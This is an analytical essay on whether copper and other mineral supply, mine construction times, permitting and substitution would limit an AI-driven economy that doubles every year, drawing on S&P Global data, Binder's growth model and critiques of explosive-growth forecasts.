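Companies can save some time by developing deposits they have already found. S&P Global counts 263 major copper discoveries between 1990 and 2025. Of these, 165 are not yet producing, and only 17 of those 165 have reached construction or final preparations for production. The 263 deposits originally held 1.4 billion tonnes of copper, some of which has since been mined. That total would last at most five and a half years if use doubled every year.

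### Delays that would shrink

Substitution would probably be faster than in the past, when it was slow largely because people kept old equipment until it wore out. In an economy that doubled every year, at least half of all equipment would be less than a year old, so engineers could design most of it around a different material from the start. Flanagan lists substitutes for copper: aluminium in power cables, electrical equipment and car radiators; optical fibre in telecommunications; and plastic in water pipes.

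Doubling copper use in the first year would take another 23 million tonnes. If all of it were for wiring, about 11.5 million tonnes of aluminium could replace it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 15 megawatt-hours per tonne for smelting, so making that aluminium would take about 170 terawatt-hours of electricity, or roughly half a percent of what the world generates in a year. The world could supply that much electricity, but it would still have to build the smelters.

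Companies can also make up for construction time by starting early. If a mine takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, companies must begin eight tonnes of new capacity for every tonne they complete. An economy with plenty of robots might manage that, though it would take a huge effort. With a delay of 17.5 years, they would have to begin about 185,000 tonnes for every tonne they complete, which is not feasible.

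Binder's method gives a rough estimate of how much construction delays slow growth. If a mine takes six years to build, the money spent on it is tied up for about three years on average before the mine produces anything. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.77 a year, that delay slows growth about as much as needing e^(0.77 × 3), or about ten, times as much equipment. Binder calculates that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, growth would fall only from 0.788 to 0.770. Six-year construction times would therefore hardly matter to an economy that was already growing this fast and had started its mines years earlier, but they would matter a lot at the beginning, when no mines had been started in advance.

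### AI in exploration and mining

Binder and others expect automated workers and researchers to shorten these delays. International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper* describes an S&P Global study of 268 mines, in which copper mines took an average of 24.1 years to develop. Discovery, exploration and technical studies took almost 12 of those years, and AI seems most likely to help with these stages. But even if AI eliminated them, the economy would double 12 times in the remaining 12 years.

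Machine learning has so far had modest results in mineral exploration. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning to enhance critical mineral deposit discovery* (Davies, Trott and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies have invested heavily in it without finding new deposits away from existing mines any faster. Data from those areas are sparse, and two geologists may label the same rock differently. *Artificial Intelligence for Mineral Exploration* (2026) adds that a program has very few known deposits to learn from, and that patterns from one region may not hold in another.

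Davies and colleagues cite an earlier literature review in which 90 percent of the studies used classifiers, programs that sort rock samples into types or flag promising areas on a map. The record of such programs is weak evidence about an AI that could do a geologist's whole job. The shortage of data is a more lasting problem, because even a brilliant geologist needs data from drilling, though robots might eventually make drilling cheaper.

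In *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration*, Caers (2025) argues that companies waste money by settling on a single interpretation of what lies underground. Many arrangements of rock can produce the same magnetic or electrical readings, so drillers often find nothing where they expected ore. He proposes using AI to generate many possible arrangements and then choose the measurements that would rule out the most. His research group at Stanford helped plan the drilling for a large copper discovery in Zambia, so he has both experience with the approach and a stake in it.

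The Zambian project, Mingomba, belongs to KoBold Metals, an exploration company whose backers include Bill Gates and Sam Altman. *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine* (Hill, 2026) reports that KoBold acquired the project in December 2022 and broke ground in 2026, before completing the engineering studies. The company expects to start sinking a shaft in early 2027, according to *KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project*.

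If KoBold keeps to its schedule, it will go from purchase to production in about a decade. Zambia's average in the S&P Global study was 34 years, the longest of 23 countries. The comparison overstates KoBold's speed because it leaves out the time that earlier owners spent on the project. KoBold still needs permits, and it has never built a mine. The ore lies about 1,700 metres down, in an area with some of the wettest underground mines in the world.

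The Mingomba mine should eventually produce more than 300,000 tonnes of copper a year. Doubling world copper output in one year would take about 77 mines of that size. At $2.3 billion each, they would cost about $180 billion, well under 1 percent of the world's yearly economic output, so they would be easy to finance but would not be ready in time.

### Permits and local consent

AI would probably do least to shorten delays caused by people's objections. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) finds that permit problems are the main reason for delay at mines due to open from 2026 onwards. The 203 operating mines in the study took 14 years on average. Another 29 still being planned will take nearly 30 years, if they open when their owners or Manalo expect.

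The Resolution copper project in Arizona was on a 35-year schedule before its owners warned that it might slip to the mid-2030s. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and opponents have fought the project in court. In Ecuador, the government revoked the environmental licence for the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it, because farmers and Indigenous groups feared for their water supply. Better software could help a company write its environmental assessment, but people nearby might still oppose the mine.

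The gap between countries is better evidence that governments can affect the delay than the increase over time. Copper mines took about 10 years in Laos and 29 in the United States. An earlier edition of the study, *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025), reports that mines opened between 2020 and 2024 took 17.8 years from discovery to opening, almost three times as long as those opened in the 1990s, which makes permits and financing look like an even larger part of the problem. But the 2026 edition includes only mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. If the earlier edition used the same rule, the choice of mines accounts for part of the increase.

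Binder argues that if a country blocked automated industry, the industry would move elsewhere. This argument is stronger for factories than for mines, because companies can build mines only where there is ore. Still, no country has a fifth of the world's copper reserves, and a government that badly wanted the revenue, or feared losing an arms race, could approve mines much faster than most governments do now.

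### Ceilings and bottlenecks

A shortage can be a bottleneck, which lasts a few years until somebody builds more capacity, or a permanent limit on growth, such as the amount of sunlight that reaches the earth. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, expect power infrastructure, electrical equipment and mineral processing to be the main constraints on AI data centres. These are all bottlenecks. Copper refining, for example, is concentrated in China, which refined 14 million of the world's 29 million tonnes in 2025 but mined less than 2 million. Other countries could build refineries, but it would take time.

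A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drew a related distinction between how fast the economy could grow with today's equipment and how fast it could grow once all its equipment suited rapid growth. Binder's yearly doubling is the rate with suitable equipment, while most bottlenecks affect growth with today's equipment.

Even so, bottlenecks could matter for a long time if one followed another. Suppose nothing could replace copper, and copper supply grew as fast as lithium supply has. The USGS reports that lithium output rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994, not counting the United States, to 290,000 tonnes in 2025, so it doubled about every five and a half years. An economy held to that pace would grow about 13 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy grows today. But it would take more than fifty years to grow as much as an economy that doubled every year would in ten.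 Copper producers might struggle to match even that pace, because they already mine about 80 times as much metal as lithium producers do.

Governments can speed up production in an emergency. American aluminium output rose more than fivefold between 1939 and 1943, doubling roughly every 19 months. But this example covers only one metal in one country, and the increase required a world war.

### Starting, slowing and ending

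People who say that material limits would stop an industrial explosion may mean that it could never start, that it would be slow, or that it would end after some number of doublings. The failure of past forecasts is good evidence only against the claim that it could never start.

An expansion could start with known reserves. Copper reserves are larger than all the copper ever mined, so they could supply a first doubling of the world's stock without new discoveries. Binder also expects the first doubling of output to take several years, which would give mining companies some time to prepare.

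The record gives much more support to the idea that materials would slow the expansion. Producers eventually met demand for nearly every metal, but often took ten or twenty years, and buyers paid high prices in the meantime. Slower growth would make a forecast of yearly doubling seriously wrong, even if no metal ever ran out.

No economy has yet grown large enough to show whether materials would eventually end the expansion. The record for copper covers about five doublings of output, with average ore grades above 0.5 percent, and includes almost nothing about the poorer ores that a much larger economy would need. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and another 5 billion would bring the total to about seven times that. Without substitutes or poorer ore, copper would therefore limit the economy to about seven times its present size, or fewer than three doublings.

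Growth must end at some point, since Nachtrieb and Smith show that even an enormous energy supply lasts only decades if demand grows fast enough. The practical question is how large the economy could become before then. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Four doublings would be enough, so growth could end fairly early and still transform the world.

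### Growth without precedent

No large economy has ever doubled in a year. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that even growth of 30 percent a year, which doubles output in less than three years, would be unprecedented. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, one participant notes that American growth stayed near 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. The other replies that growth has accelerated before and has sometimes exceeded 10 percent.

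Binder replies that no past economy could manufacture its own workers. If he is right, slow growth in the past is weak evidence that growth must stay slow. But this also weakens the case for expecting materials to keep up, because miners and buyers have never had to adapt to an economy that doubles every year. Anyone who discounts the historical record on growth because of automation needs a separate reason to trust it on copper. Automated labour in mines is one such reason, but the argument for it has to rest on how mines work, since the failure of earlier forecasts does not establish it.

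The foundation's main criticism is that models of explosive growth depend on a fragile assumption, that doubling capital doubles output. The growth rate stays constant only if this holds, and depletion is one reason it might not. If output instead rises with capital to the power of 0.9, doubling capital raises output by 87 percent. Each unit of capital then produces 21 percent less than at the start after capital has grown tenfold, and half as much after it has grown a thousandfold. If the power is 0.7, output per unit of capital halves after only tenfold growth. An expansion would therefore slow gradually if the departure from the assumption were small, but almost at once if it were large.

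The foundation also cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that new ideas are getting harder to find. To keep technology improving at the same pace, the United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years. By the same relationship, progress ten times as fast would need ten times the effort at first, then a doubling about every 16 months. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers could if it doubled every year. In mining, though, much of the time goes into testing new methods on real ore, which more researchers may not speed up.

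### From a possible expansion to a likely one

Showing that an economy could double every year doesn't show that it probably will, as a commenter objected when reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder. Machines would have to do almost every job, their owners would have to reinvest most of the output, and governments would have to allow it. Binder's best argument on the last two points is that a country that held back would fall far behind one that didn't, so he expects that somebody would always be willing to go ahead. This argument makes a permanent worldwide ban look difficult, but it is less convincing about speed, because even eager governments may spend a large share of output on their citizens or face resistance to new mines and power stations.

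Failed forecasts are also a reason for caution about predictions of growth. The US Bureau of Mines, the Paley Commission and American nuclear officials mostly expected too much growth in mineral use or the number of reactors. Each extended or expected a fast trend, and growth then slowed for reasons that had little to do with resources running out. Their errors don't refute Binder, because none of them was assessing an economy without a labour shortage, but anyone who cites failed forecasts of shortage as a warning should count these errors too.

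### A case study in long-range forecasting

*Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, a LessWrong forum post, examines the book for "Can we know what to do about AI?", a project on whether anyone can usefully forecast AI. The writer first knew the book from other people's descriptions, and after reading it concluded that both critics and sympathisers had misrepresented it. For instance, critics often accused it of ignoring substitution, although it discusses the subject at length.

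The post compares Meadows and colleagues with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about the dangers of advanced AI. Both warned of a threat on a scale the world had never faced, and both thought it could arrive with little notice because people tend to expect steady change and are slow to recognise exponential growth. One reader commented that people who fear one of these disasters often regard those who fear the other with "deep suspicion".

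*The Limits to Growth* called collapse the most probable result of existing trends. The writer was therefore too generous in admiring how carefully the book qualified its claims and in describing its scenarios as thought experiments.

The case is most useful for showing how to write a forecast that others can check. Much of the argument over *The Limits to Growth* has been about whether it made predictions at all, because its conditions and conclusions were hard to separate. Forecasts of AI-driven growth could lead to the same dispute. Binder's calculation will have failed if machines do nearly all the work, their owners reinvest most of the output, and the economy still takes ten years to double. Growth of 4 percent a year in 2045 would not refute it if robots still did only half the world's physical work, because its main condition would not have been met.
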